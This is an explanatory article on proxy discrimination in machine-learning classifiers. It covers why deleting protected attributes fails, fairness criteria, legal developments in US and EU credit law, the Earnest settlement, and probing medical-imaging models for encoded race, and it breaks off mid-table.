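# Fairness in machine-learning classifiers: proxies, hidden attributes and the cost of ignoring them

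## Why deleting the race or gender column is not enough

A classifier is a rule that uses information about a case to predict an outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a scan shows disease. Each piece of information, such as an income, a postcode or a pixel, is called a feature, and the outcome is called the label. Machine learning builds the rule from past cases with known labels, adjusting it until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible. Many classifiers, including neural networks, first turn the features into a list of numbers, called the representation, and then compute the prediction from that list.

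Banks, employers and courts use classifiers' predictions to make decisions about people, so the law and ethics of discrimination apply. A protected attribute is a trait such as race, sex or age on which a decision should not depend. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022, *Fairness and Machine Learning*). A developer who has to comply with such a law will usually think first of deleting the protected column from the data.

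### Fairness through unawareness

Researchers call deleting the race or gender column "fairness through unawareness". *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) defines an algorithm as fair under this approach if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes. People affected by such systems often have the same idea. When participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) wrote their own fairness criteria, nine wrote criteria that simply named features to leave out of training. One participant excluded gender, foreign-worker status and the telephone entry.

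Unawareness is easy to check, because anyone can read the list of inputs. It also suits a legal view that looks for explicit use of a trait and pays less attention to effects, and US credit regulation moved towards that view in 2026. In a rule published on April 22 and in force since July 21, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than another. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the Bureau had never taken that position before, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, adds in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts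 may not agree with the Bureau's reading.

As a technical measure, though, unawareness usually fails because other features carry the same information as the deleted one, a problem called redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) includes it in a catalogue of discriminatory practices, as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness". The paper's example is a study of Facebook users that predicted whether a man was gay from the share of his male friends who said they were gay. Deleting the man's own entry would have hidden very little. The best-known case is redlining, which means denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of color, and it is much older than machine learning.

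A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that partly reveals a protected attribute, though definitions in the literature differ. Some proxies are hard to anticipate. Barocas and colleagues report that classifiers can predict a person's sex from a retinal photograph with very high accuracy. They also imagine a start-up that predicts income from DNA. Its predictions might be better than chance in the United States, because DNA reveals ancestry and ancestry correlates with income there. The start-up could not prevent this by deleting a short list of genetic markers.

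Nor does any single feature have to reveal much. When Barocas and colleagues wrote, visiting the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female, far too small to identify anyone's gender. A browsing history contains a great many such correlations, and they add up. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, with the two averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best possible guess at a person's group from that one feature is right 54% of the time, barely better than a coin. From 100 independent features of the same kind it is right 84% of the time, and from 400, 98%. (With n features the accuracy is Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.)

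If a classifier relied on the protected column, retraining it without that column tends to produce a classifier that computes nearly the same function from the remaining columns. Removing the obvious proxies as well may not help for long. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that less intuitive proxies simply take their place. Deleting the column can hide the protected attribute, however, when someone has picked a small set of features by hand to be roughly independent of one another, because the other features may then not encode it well.

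### A lender with two postcodes

Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in group A, of whom 70% repay, and 500 in group B, of whom 50% repay. Group A lives mostly in the north of the city (80%), and group B mostly in the south (80%). Within each group, the repayment rate is the same in every postcode.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 (280 repay) | 100 (50 repay) | 500 (330 repay) | 66% |
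| South | 100 (70 repay) | 400 (200 repay) | 500 (270 repay) | 54% |
| Whole city | 500 (350 repay) | 500 (250 repay) | 1,000 (600 repay) | 60% |

The lender requires a repayment rate of at least 60%, for example because it earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses one and a half on a default. If the classifier had the group column, it would score every member of A at 70% and every member of B at 50%, so the lender would approve all of A and none of B. To avoid this, the lender deletes the column, which leaves postcode as the only feature. The classifier now scores everyone in the north at 66% and everyone in the south at 54%, so the lender approves only applicants from the north, who make up 80% of A and 20% of B.

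A 20-point gap in repayment has become a 60-point gap in approvals because the cutoff turns a modest difference in scores into approval for one half of the city and rejection for the other. Of the 250 members of B who would repay, 200 live in the south and are refused loans, while 120 members of A who will default get them. Deleting the column still helped, since the approval gap was 100 points with it in place. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) makes the same point more generally, saying that unawareness reduces explicit bias but leaves the discrimination that comes through correlated features such as location.

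Postcode is useful to this classifier only as a proxy for group. Someone who guesses A for every northerner and B for every southerner is right 80% of the time. Approving by group would earn the lender 125 units, approving by postcode earns 75, and approving everybody earns nothing, so the whole 75 comes from the partial information postcode gives about group membership. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of information by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. They then take its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The lender's postcode reaches 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

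A lender can discriminate in this way without intending to. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a bank whose system trains on twenty years of loan records that don't include skin colour. The system predicts that people from one postcode are likely to default, and the bank ends up denying loans to people of a particular origin.

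Ignoring race in lending decisions can change little. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compared several lending rules using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, along with data on race and later defaults. A lender who ignored race and applied one cutoff to everyone kept 99.3% of the profit available to a lender who set a separate cutoff for each race. Under both rules, among applicants who would not have defaulted, Black applicants had a significantly harder time getting a loan than others.

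### Three measures of the gap

Whether the lender's result is unfair depends partly on what one compares. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, and Barocas and colleagues reduce them to three basic ones.

Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive predictions at the same rate. For the lender, P(approved | A) would have to equal P(approved | B). The rates are 80% and 20%, so the lender fails the criterion by 60 points. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections. A firm could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. The criterion also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups differ in the outcome. A lender who foresaw every repayment would approve 70% of A and 50% of B, and so would not satisfy it.

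Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, requires every group to have the same true positive rate (here, the share of repayers whom the lender approves) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters whom it approves). Among repayers, the lender approves 280 of 350 in A (80%) and 50 of 250 in B (20%). Among defaulters, it approves 120 of 150 in A (80%) and 50 of 250 in B (20%). Both rates differ by 60 percentage points between the groups. Within each group, the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate because postcode carries no information about who will repay.

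A perfect classifier passes this test, which is much of the test's appeal. But the criterion assumes that the labels are correct, and they can be wrong in ways that differ by group. Arrest records, for example, partly reflect where the police patrol. Ceccon and colleagues injected several kinds of bias into the training data of seven datasets and found that biased labels combined with proxies could do far more damage than having too few examples from the disadvantaged group, a problem that gets more attention.

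Calibration by group requires that a given score correspond to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group. If the classifier gives people a score of 66%, then 66% of them should repay in both A and B. The lender's scores fail this test too. Northerners in A repay at 70% and northerners in B at 50%, so their score is 4 points too low for A and 16 points too high for B. In the south, the score is 16 points too low for A and 4 points too high for B. Deleting the group column caused this failure, because the earlier scores of 70% for A and 50% for B were calibrated by group.

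Ordinary training, which minimises average error with no fairness constraint, tends to produce calibration by group if the classifier can detect who belongs to which group. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model on US census data to predict income and found it close to calibrated for white, Black and Asian people, and for men and women. Calibration by group generally fails when the classifier cannot detect the group.

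When the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs (their base rates, 70% and 50% for the lender), a developer cannot satisfy all three criteria at once, except in degenerate cases. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that calibration within groups conflicts with a criterion closely related to equalized odds unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no imperfect score with any predictive value can meet even two of the three.

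The conflict came to public attention through COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not take race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones, which violates equalized odds. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. These findings can both be true of the same score, and a conflict like this is to be expected when base rates differ between groups. Smola and Smola note that researchers studying educational and employment tests reached a similar impasse in the 1960s and 1970s.

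All three checks require data on who belongs to which group. A lender can keep the group column out of the classifier, but if it also deletes the column from its own records, it can no longer compute any of the numbers above.

### Two ways of looking beyond the obvious

A salient attribute is a property of the input that a classifier detects easily, whether or not it is protected or relevant to the task. Part of the advice to look beyond salient attributes is meant for the developer, who has to look for proxies for race or gender as well as the column that records it, which the lender did not do.

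The other is to get the classifier to rely on relevant features when irrelevant ones are easier to detect. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. The only shop that sells sneakers stocks small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with larger feet happen to be faster. Colour therefore separates fast runners from slow ones quite reliably, and the rule will pass any test on other runners who buy from the same shop. If the shop changes its stock, the rule stops working. Sneaker colour is a shortcut, meaning an easily detected feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A shortcut doesn't have to involve a protected attribute, and it may be a feature nobody thought to record. Neural networks are prone to shortcuts because of the way they train.

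The two problems overlap when the easy feature is demographic. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) calls this demographic shortcut learning and treats it as a real risk. In its experiments, every model trained in the ordinary way encoded demographic information more strongly than accurate prediction required.

The case for looking beyond salient attributes such as race and gender is that deleting those columns is not enough, and that developers should make the classifier depend on information relevant to the task. A lender's classifier would then depend on debts, earnings and payment history, but not on demographic group or postcode.

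The main difficulty is that a proxy may also carry information the task needs. Suppose the lender's data contains income instead of postcode, 80% of A and 20% of B have high incomes, and repayment depends on income alone, at about 77% for high earners and 43% for low earners. The groups still repay at 70% and 50%. A lender who approves only high earners still approves 80% of A and 20% of B, the same 60-point gap, and income predicts group as well as postcode did. But this lender is judging people by something that affects whether they will repay. Deleting postcode would remove only the lender's guess about group, while deleting income would leave it unable to tell applicants with a 77% chance of repaying from those with a 43% chance, so it would have to treat all 1,000 applicants alike.

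Some developers go further than unawareness and remove every feature that correlates strongly with group membership, such as postcode and income. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls this method suppression. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) warned that withholding redundant encodings often removes criteria with a justifiable bearing on the decision. In medicine, the right medication sometimes depends on race, where race correlates with an underlying cause, and Barocas and colleagues note that making prescriptions independent of race can harm the patients the rule was meant to protect. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* concludes that in many practical applications the most accurate and most equitable models need some encoded demographic information.

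Barocas (2019) observes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to say how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected attribute before it is worrying, or how relevant the feature must be to excuse the correlation.

Statistics can help with the easy cases. Members of A and B with the same income repay at the same rate, but those with the same postcode do not, so a lender who kept the group records could tell the two features apart. Hardt and colleagues show that this does not always work. They construct two scenarios in which outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the best score combines financial behaviour with a pure stand-in for group, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, the best score is simply income. Any test that uses only outcomes, groups and scores therefore gives the same result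 for profiling by language as for lending by income. Access to the features does not help much either, unless someone knows what they mean. Hardt and colleagues conclude that resolving a fairness concern requires substantial investigation of the particular domain.

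## Deciding which uses of a feature are unfair

A developer who wants to stop a classifier from discriminating by proxy has to decide what counts as discrimination by proxy. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" could mean only that an applicant's zip code makes their race easier to guess. It could also mean that a lender's model relies on zip code, or that the model relies on it because it is informative about race. A model can fit one description without fitting the others, and people disagree about which is unfair.

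### Seven elements of proxy discrimination

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, broke earlier definitions down into seven relationships between a feature, a protected attribute and a model's predictions. For a credit model that uses zip codes, they look like this:

| Element | General meaning | In the zip code case |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The feature predicts the attribute | Zip code makes an applicant's race easier to guess |
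| Proxy use | The feature affects the prediction | Changing the zip code changes some applicants' scores |
| Target unused | The attribute itself does not affect the prediction | The model has no race column |
| Bottom-line impact | Predictions differ with the attribute | Approval rates differ by race |
| Consequential use | Using the feature causes that difference | Without zip code, the gap in approvals shrinks |
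| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the feature because it predicts the attribute | Zip code would lose its weight if it stopped tracking race |
| Substitution | The model uses the feature because it lacks the attribute | Zip code loses weight once the model has race |

For Tschantz, a feature without capacity is not a proxy, and proxy discrimination generally requires use as well. The other elements strengthen a charge of proxy discrimination, but no fixed number of them settles it. The lender with two postcodes meets all seven elements, so it is an unusually clear case.

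Capacity alone is a very weak test, since most interesting variables correlate at least weakly with race. The correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to a protected attribute in the world as a whole, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. If a company sells a hiring model worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it is unclear which population should be used to decide whether the feature is a proxy. The correlation can also depend on what other features are known. The language someone speaks at home is a much better clue to whether they are an immigrant if one also knows which country they live in.

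A feature that correlates with race may not be a proxy for it. A genetic test for sickle haemoglobin correlates with race, but a clinic that uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia is plainly interested in the gene. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race here, however strong the correlation.

The last three elements in the table are about causes, so a developer has to run an experiment to establish them. To test whether the use of zip code is consequential, the developer can remove zip code and see whether the gap in approvals shrinks. But the result can depend on whether the developer deletes the value, marks it as missing or replaces it with an average. Retraining the model afterwards also changes the experiment from a test of that particular model to a test of what the learning algorithm does with the data.

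To test for substitution, an auditor can train the model with and without race and compare the weight on zip code. If the weight falls when race is included, this suggests that zip code was standing in for race. The test can mislead when two features are equally good predictors. For example, ridge regression, a common method that spreads weight across correlated features, gives two identical features a weight of 0.5 each, but gives either one a weight of 1 when it is used alone. The auditor would therefore conclude that each feature is a proxy for the other.

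### Cases that divide the definitions

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, gave a definition that a program can check. It requires access to the model's internal steps. A model has proxy use if one of its intermediate computations is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. They measure association as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z),

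where X is the result of the intermediate computation, Z is the protected attribute, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 0 when X and Z are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Influence is the chance that the prediction changes when one replaces a person's X with the X of another person picked at random. The analyst chooses a threshold for each. These thresholds matter a great deal: the two-postcode lender's feature has an influence of 0.5 but an association of only 0.16, even though it identifies an applicant's group 80% of the time.

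The association has to run in both directions, because a rich enough set of inputs will almost always reveal race. If that were sufficient, nearly every machine-learned model would count as using a proxy. Suppose a bank lends in a mixture of zip codes, some mostly white and some mostly Black. The bank could infer applicants' race from their addresses, but its rule doesn't separate the groups, so Datta and colleagues find no proxy use. They do find it if the bank sorts zip codes into mostly white and mostly Black ones and then uses the result.

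Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, ask what would happen if someone set the proxy by hand. A prediction R shows no proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy P,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

The expression do(P = p) means setting P to p for everyone, rather than looking only at the people who already have that value. Someone has to choose which of the variables affected by the protected attribute to label as proxies.

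This condition still allows a lender to use features that the proxy influences. Suppose an applicant's insurance bill X depends on race A, neighbourhood P and other factors N, so that X = αA + βP + N. The lender can subtract the neighbourhood's contribution and use the score λ(X − βP) = λ(αA + N), which stays the same when an applicant moves. Regressing the bill on neighbourhood alone isn't enough to find β, because race affects both. The score still depends on race through α. This is acceptable from what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint, which accepts the influence of race unless it passes through a proxy.

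For Prince and Schwarcz, whether a feature is a proxy depends on why it is useful. In their best-known example, a life insurer barred from using genetic information uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it correlates with a genetic predisposition to the disease. An insurer that already had everyone's genetic test results would learn nothing more from membership, so it is a proxy.

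Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, describes a case that this definition handles less well. A bank trains an algorithm without race, but the algorithm uses zip code to predict repayment, and the bank rejects a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. Zip code also tracks wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment among applicants of the same race. Hellman argues that zip code is therefore not a proxy for race under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, this is proxy discrimination if someone has labelled zip code a proxy and moving everyone to another zip code would change the scores. Under Datta and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether the model's grouping of zip codes closely matches a division by race.

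Datta and colleagues describe a bank that favours white areas but hides this by also making offers to people who show little interest in a loan and probably won't accept. Suppose half the applicants in every area are keen, and the bank makes offers to the keen ones in white areas and the uninterested ones in Black areas. Both areas then have an offer rate of 50%, so the bank satisfies demographic parity, although most of the people who take out loans will be in white areas.

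Datta and colleagues count this as proxy use, because the division by area affects who gets an offer. Kilbertus and colleagues' main condition misses it, because the offer rate would be 50% whether everyone lived in a white area or everyone lived in a Black area. Their stricter variant, which compares people whose other features are the same, catches it, since a keen applicant gets an offer in a white area but not in a Black area.

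Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is the right one. In Tschantz's view, research that tries to define it exactly and then eliminate it will either use an artificially narrow concept or disallow almost all classification. A developer still has to choose what to test for, and that choice depends on why using a proxy is considered wrong.

### Should a proxy count as the trait itself?

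Hellman thinks that the rival definitions all describe ways people really use the word "proxy", and that studying examples can't settle which one is correct. The more useful question is whether a decision based on the feature should be treated, legally and morally, as though it were based on the protected trait. If it should, the decision-maker needs the same strong justification as someone who openly uses race or sex. Sometimes the decision-maker will have one, so using a proxy in this sense is not always wrong. But even a strong correlation does not by itself show that the feature should be treated this way.

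According to Hellman, whether a use of a feature is unfair depends on what discrimination is and on why some traits are protected. Philosophers disagree about both. Some hold that people discriminate by race only if race is their own reason for acting. On this view, a machine-learning system would almost never use a proxy unless a person had told it to, because it has no such reasons. Others hold that it is enough for race to cause the difference in treatment, as when an employer who sincerely rejects racism still reads a Black applicant's CV less favourably.

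Hellman takes the causal view and thinks race and sex are protected because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them, so a feature should count as a proxy when using it expresses something similar. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same thing as marking down women. A preference for students whose parents did not go to college doesn't express what a racial preference would, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students. Zip code is a harder case, because many people know the history of redlining.

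Hellman offers these verdicts as illustrations and does not defend their premises in the article. Such verdicts also work best for features with a public meaning. A classifier may combine hundreds of features that each reveal a little about race, and it is hard to see what that combination would express to anyone. Someone who objects to such a proxy will probably need to appeal to its effects.

The opposing view is that a decision-maker may use a relevant feature even if it correlates with a group. Kilbertus and colleagues allow for this with what they call a resolving variable, one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department their rate was slightly higher than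 men's. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical viewpoint, any other path from sex to the admission decision would still need a justification. Deciding which variables are resolving is a moral judgement that the data cannot settle, and someone could reasonably ask why women were applying to more competitive departments.

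US law has a similar idea in business necessity, a defence for practices that harm one group more than another. But a learning algorithm picks features because they predict the label, so if "relevant" means only "predictive", every feature it picks is relevant and the defence excuses nearly any model. Tschantz cites several legal scholars who worry about this. Two others, Grimmelmann and Westreich, would make employers explain why their model works, and would presume that an employer who cannot is in effect using the protected attribute.

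That seems a more useful standard than correlation with the outcome. The bank in Hellman's example would have to say what zip code adds to its predictions of repayment beyond income and wealth. If it adds nothing, the bank can drop zip code with little loss of accuracy. If it adds something, the bank has to find out what, and may discover that the added information is largely a proxy for race.

Alexander and Cole, whom Tschantz also discusses, argue that open reliance on race reinforces prejudice in a way that covert reliance does not, and they hesitate to condemn a proxy that nobody has noticed. Leniency toward unnoticed proxies would reward companies for not examining their own models, which Grimmelmann and Westreich want to avoid.

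### When the label is the problem

A label can also stand in for something else. In Tschantz's example, a parole board wants to know who will reoffend but cannot observe every crime, so it predicts who will be convicted again. Like arrest records, that label can be wrong more often for one group than for another.

The best-known example is a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' medical records. The algorithm did not use race. It used insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

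However, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Black patients therefore received lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. At the 97th percentile, above which patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

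The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so a developer who checked only its calibration by group would have found little wrong. Searching the inputs for proxies would not have helped much either. The mistake was to predict cost when the programme's purpose was to help people in poor health. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, the measured bias fell by 84%.

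### What US and EU law allow

US law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Datta and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power* as a case of disparate impact, in which a company discriminated against Black employees by requiring a high-school diploma that had little to do with competence in the jobs.

Using a proxy can count as disparate treatment or disparate impact. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans lifelong preference for state jobs. Hellman notes that 97.7% of veterans were men at the time. The Court held that the law was disparate treatment of women only if the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on them, and not merely in spite of it. A Justice Department memorandum of July 2025, which Hellman quotes,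 similarly warns organisations that receive federal money against neutral criteria, such as "lived experience", if they design or apply them in order to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristics. When a classifier picks up a proxy without anyone intending it, the case therefore falls mostly under disparate-impact law.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing that law. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the change, traces it to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) followed with its 2026 rule on credit, which ended an "effects test" that had been in the regulations since 1977. The Bureau had already told Congress that it was looking for direct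 evidence of intentional discrimination rather than disparate impact, the law firm Venable reports in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate-impact enforcement in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The CFPB bases its case on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It concluded that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in employment, age and housing law, according to Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B*. The older regulation was based on the Act's legislative history. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*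 (2026). Rouzer's text is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund. The lawsuit is the second of its kind, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Lenders must still consider disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws such as New Jersey's are unaffected. The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and most car loans. The same zip code feature could therefore create much more federal legal risk in a mortgage model than in a credit card model.

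Using a protected attribute to make a classifier fairer has its own legal risks. A lender who sets a different cutoff for each race is treating applicants differently by race, whatever the motive. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders have used to reach groups with less access to credit. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for these programmes. Some researchers favour a compromise in which the learning algorithm has access to the attribute during training but the finished classifier does not. Tschantz mentions the idea that this may be acceptable even where classifying people by the attribute is not.

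In the European Union, a developer may have trouble getting the data because data protection law restricts the processing of sensitive information such as ethnic origin and health. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The processing had to be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, had to be inadequate. Developers also had to limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from third parties and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in 2026, would have extended the exception to systems that are not high-risk. The 2024 conditions may no longer be current, so a developer who wants to rely on the exception needs to check the amended text.

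### The Earnest settlement

Earnest, a private student lender, used a scorecard to decide who could refinance a loan and at what price. Until September 13, 2017, the scorecard included the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's average rate of loan defaults for a particular college. An applicant's score therefore depended partly on how other people from the same college had repaid their loans.

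According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the case, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied these allegations, and no court ruled on the evidence because the agreement took the place of a lawsuit. The document doesn't give approval rates by race, so it is impossible to tell from it how large the alleged effect was.

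In Tschantz's terms, the Attorney General alleged proxy use (the default rate affected scores), bottom-line impact (outcomes differed by race) and consequential use (the default rate caused the difference). Nobody alleged that Earnest had used race itself, or that it had chosen the variable because of its connection with race. Prince and Schwarcz might not call the variable a proxy, because a college's default rate plausibly carries information about its graduates' earnings and would then help to predict repayment even among borrowers of the same race. Using it could still be unfair, since an applicant with a good job and a clean credit history could lose points for having attended a college with a high default rate.

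The scorecard with the default rate was much simpler than the emphasis on artificial intelligence in the press release *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) suggests, because people had chosen both its variables and their weights. Machine learning may have raised a different problem in a later model, for new student loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest had designed this model at least partly to replicate the refinancing decisions, which the settlement document calls arbitrary. If so, the model was learning to predict the company's past decisions rather than who would repay.

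The Attorney General argued that using the default rate violated the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, through that, the state's consumer protection law, and that it was also an unfair practice under state law in its own right. The CFPB's rule has since weakened the federal argument, at least until the courts rule on it. But it does not change Massachusetts law, so a lender in Earnest's position would still have reason to worry about a similar case today.

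Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed not to use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in any current or future model. The ban applies even if using these two variables in a new model would harm no one. For other variables, Earnest has to test its lending models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It also has to keep each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and any repayment history. The list of required records does not mention race, which Earnest would have to know or estimate to compare outcomes between racial groups.

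## Testing whether a classifier detects and uses a hidden attribute

An auditor who suspects that a classifier has learned race or sex needs to find out whether anyone can recover the attribute from the inputs or the representation, whether the predictions depend on it, and whether error rates differ between groups. Each question needs its own test, because the answer is often yes to one and no to another. A classifier encodes an attribute if someone can recover it from the representation better than by chance. It uses the attribute if its predictions change when someone changes or removes that information.

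### Reading race from an X-ray

Much of the work on these tests followed the discovery that neural networks can tell a patient's race from a medical scan, which radiologists had widely believed nobody could do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99. On X-rays from a collection they had not trained on, they scored between 0.91 and 0.98 for Asian, Black and white patients. The method also scored 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

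Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance (0.55), and so did breast density (0.54). Models using a patient's diagnoses scored 0.61 at best, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build scored 0.65. The networks still recognised Black patients at 0.95 in X-rays that showed no disease, and at 0.96 after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density. Their performance did not vary appreciably with the patient's age or sex, and it held up when all the images came from the same equipment or the same hospital.

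The information about race was spread across the image. In most cases, networks could recognise race from a ninth of the image almost as well as from the whole. They could also recognise it in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

Some of these checks are weaker than others. The clipping may have left some bone in the images. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUROC of only 0.75, so disease may matter more than the other checks suggest. However, balancing the data may also have left the network with fewer images to learn from.

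Later research has partly explained how AI models recognise race in chest X-rays. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) found that the count of pixels at each shade of grey is enough to identify race, without any anatomy. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the X-ray's technical settings also affect this recognition, and that correcting for them reduces bias in diagnosis.

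An X-ray has no race column to delete, and Gichoya and colleagues think it may be impossible to remove the information about race in another way. They trained their networks specifically to detect race, so their result shows that the images contain this information but not whether a network trained to detect disease would rely on it.

### How to train a probe

To find out what a disease classifier encodes, an auditor trains a probe, which is a separate small classifier that predicts the attribute from the main model's representation. The usual steps are:

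1. Freeze the trained model, run every image through it and save the list of numbers it computes just before its prediction. DenseNet-121, a common image network, produces 1,024 numbers per image.
2. Divide the patients, rather than the images, into a training set and a test set. Otherwise the probe might do well by recognising patients it has trained on.
3. Train a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict the attribute from the saved numbers.
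4. Compute the probe's AUROC on the test patients.

An AUROC of 0.83 for race means the probe ranks a random Black patient above a random white one 83% of the time, not that it is right about 83% of patients. In a hospital where 80% of patients are white, a probe that always guesses "white" is right 80% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5.

A probe can detect attributes that experts can't. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, trained probes on CheXzero, a chest X-ray model that learned from images and text without disease labels. They compared the probes with three radiologists on 480 X-rays, balanced by sex, age and race. The probes reached 0.92 for sex and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. The radiologists identified sex fairly well but were only marginally better than guessing on race.

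An AUROC above 0.5 says less about the model than one might think. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, trained the same kind of probe on four networks:

| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
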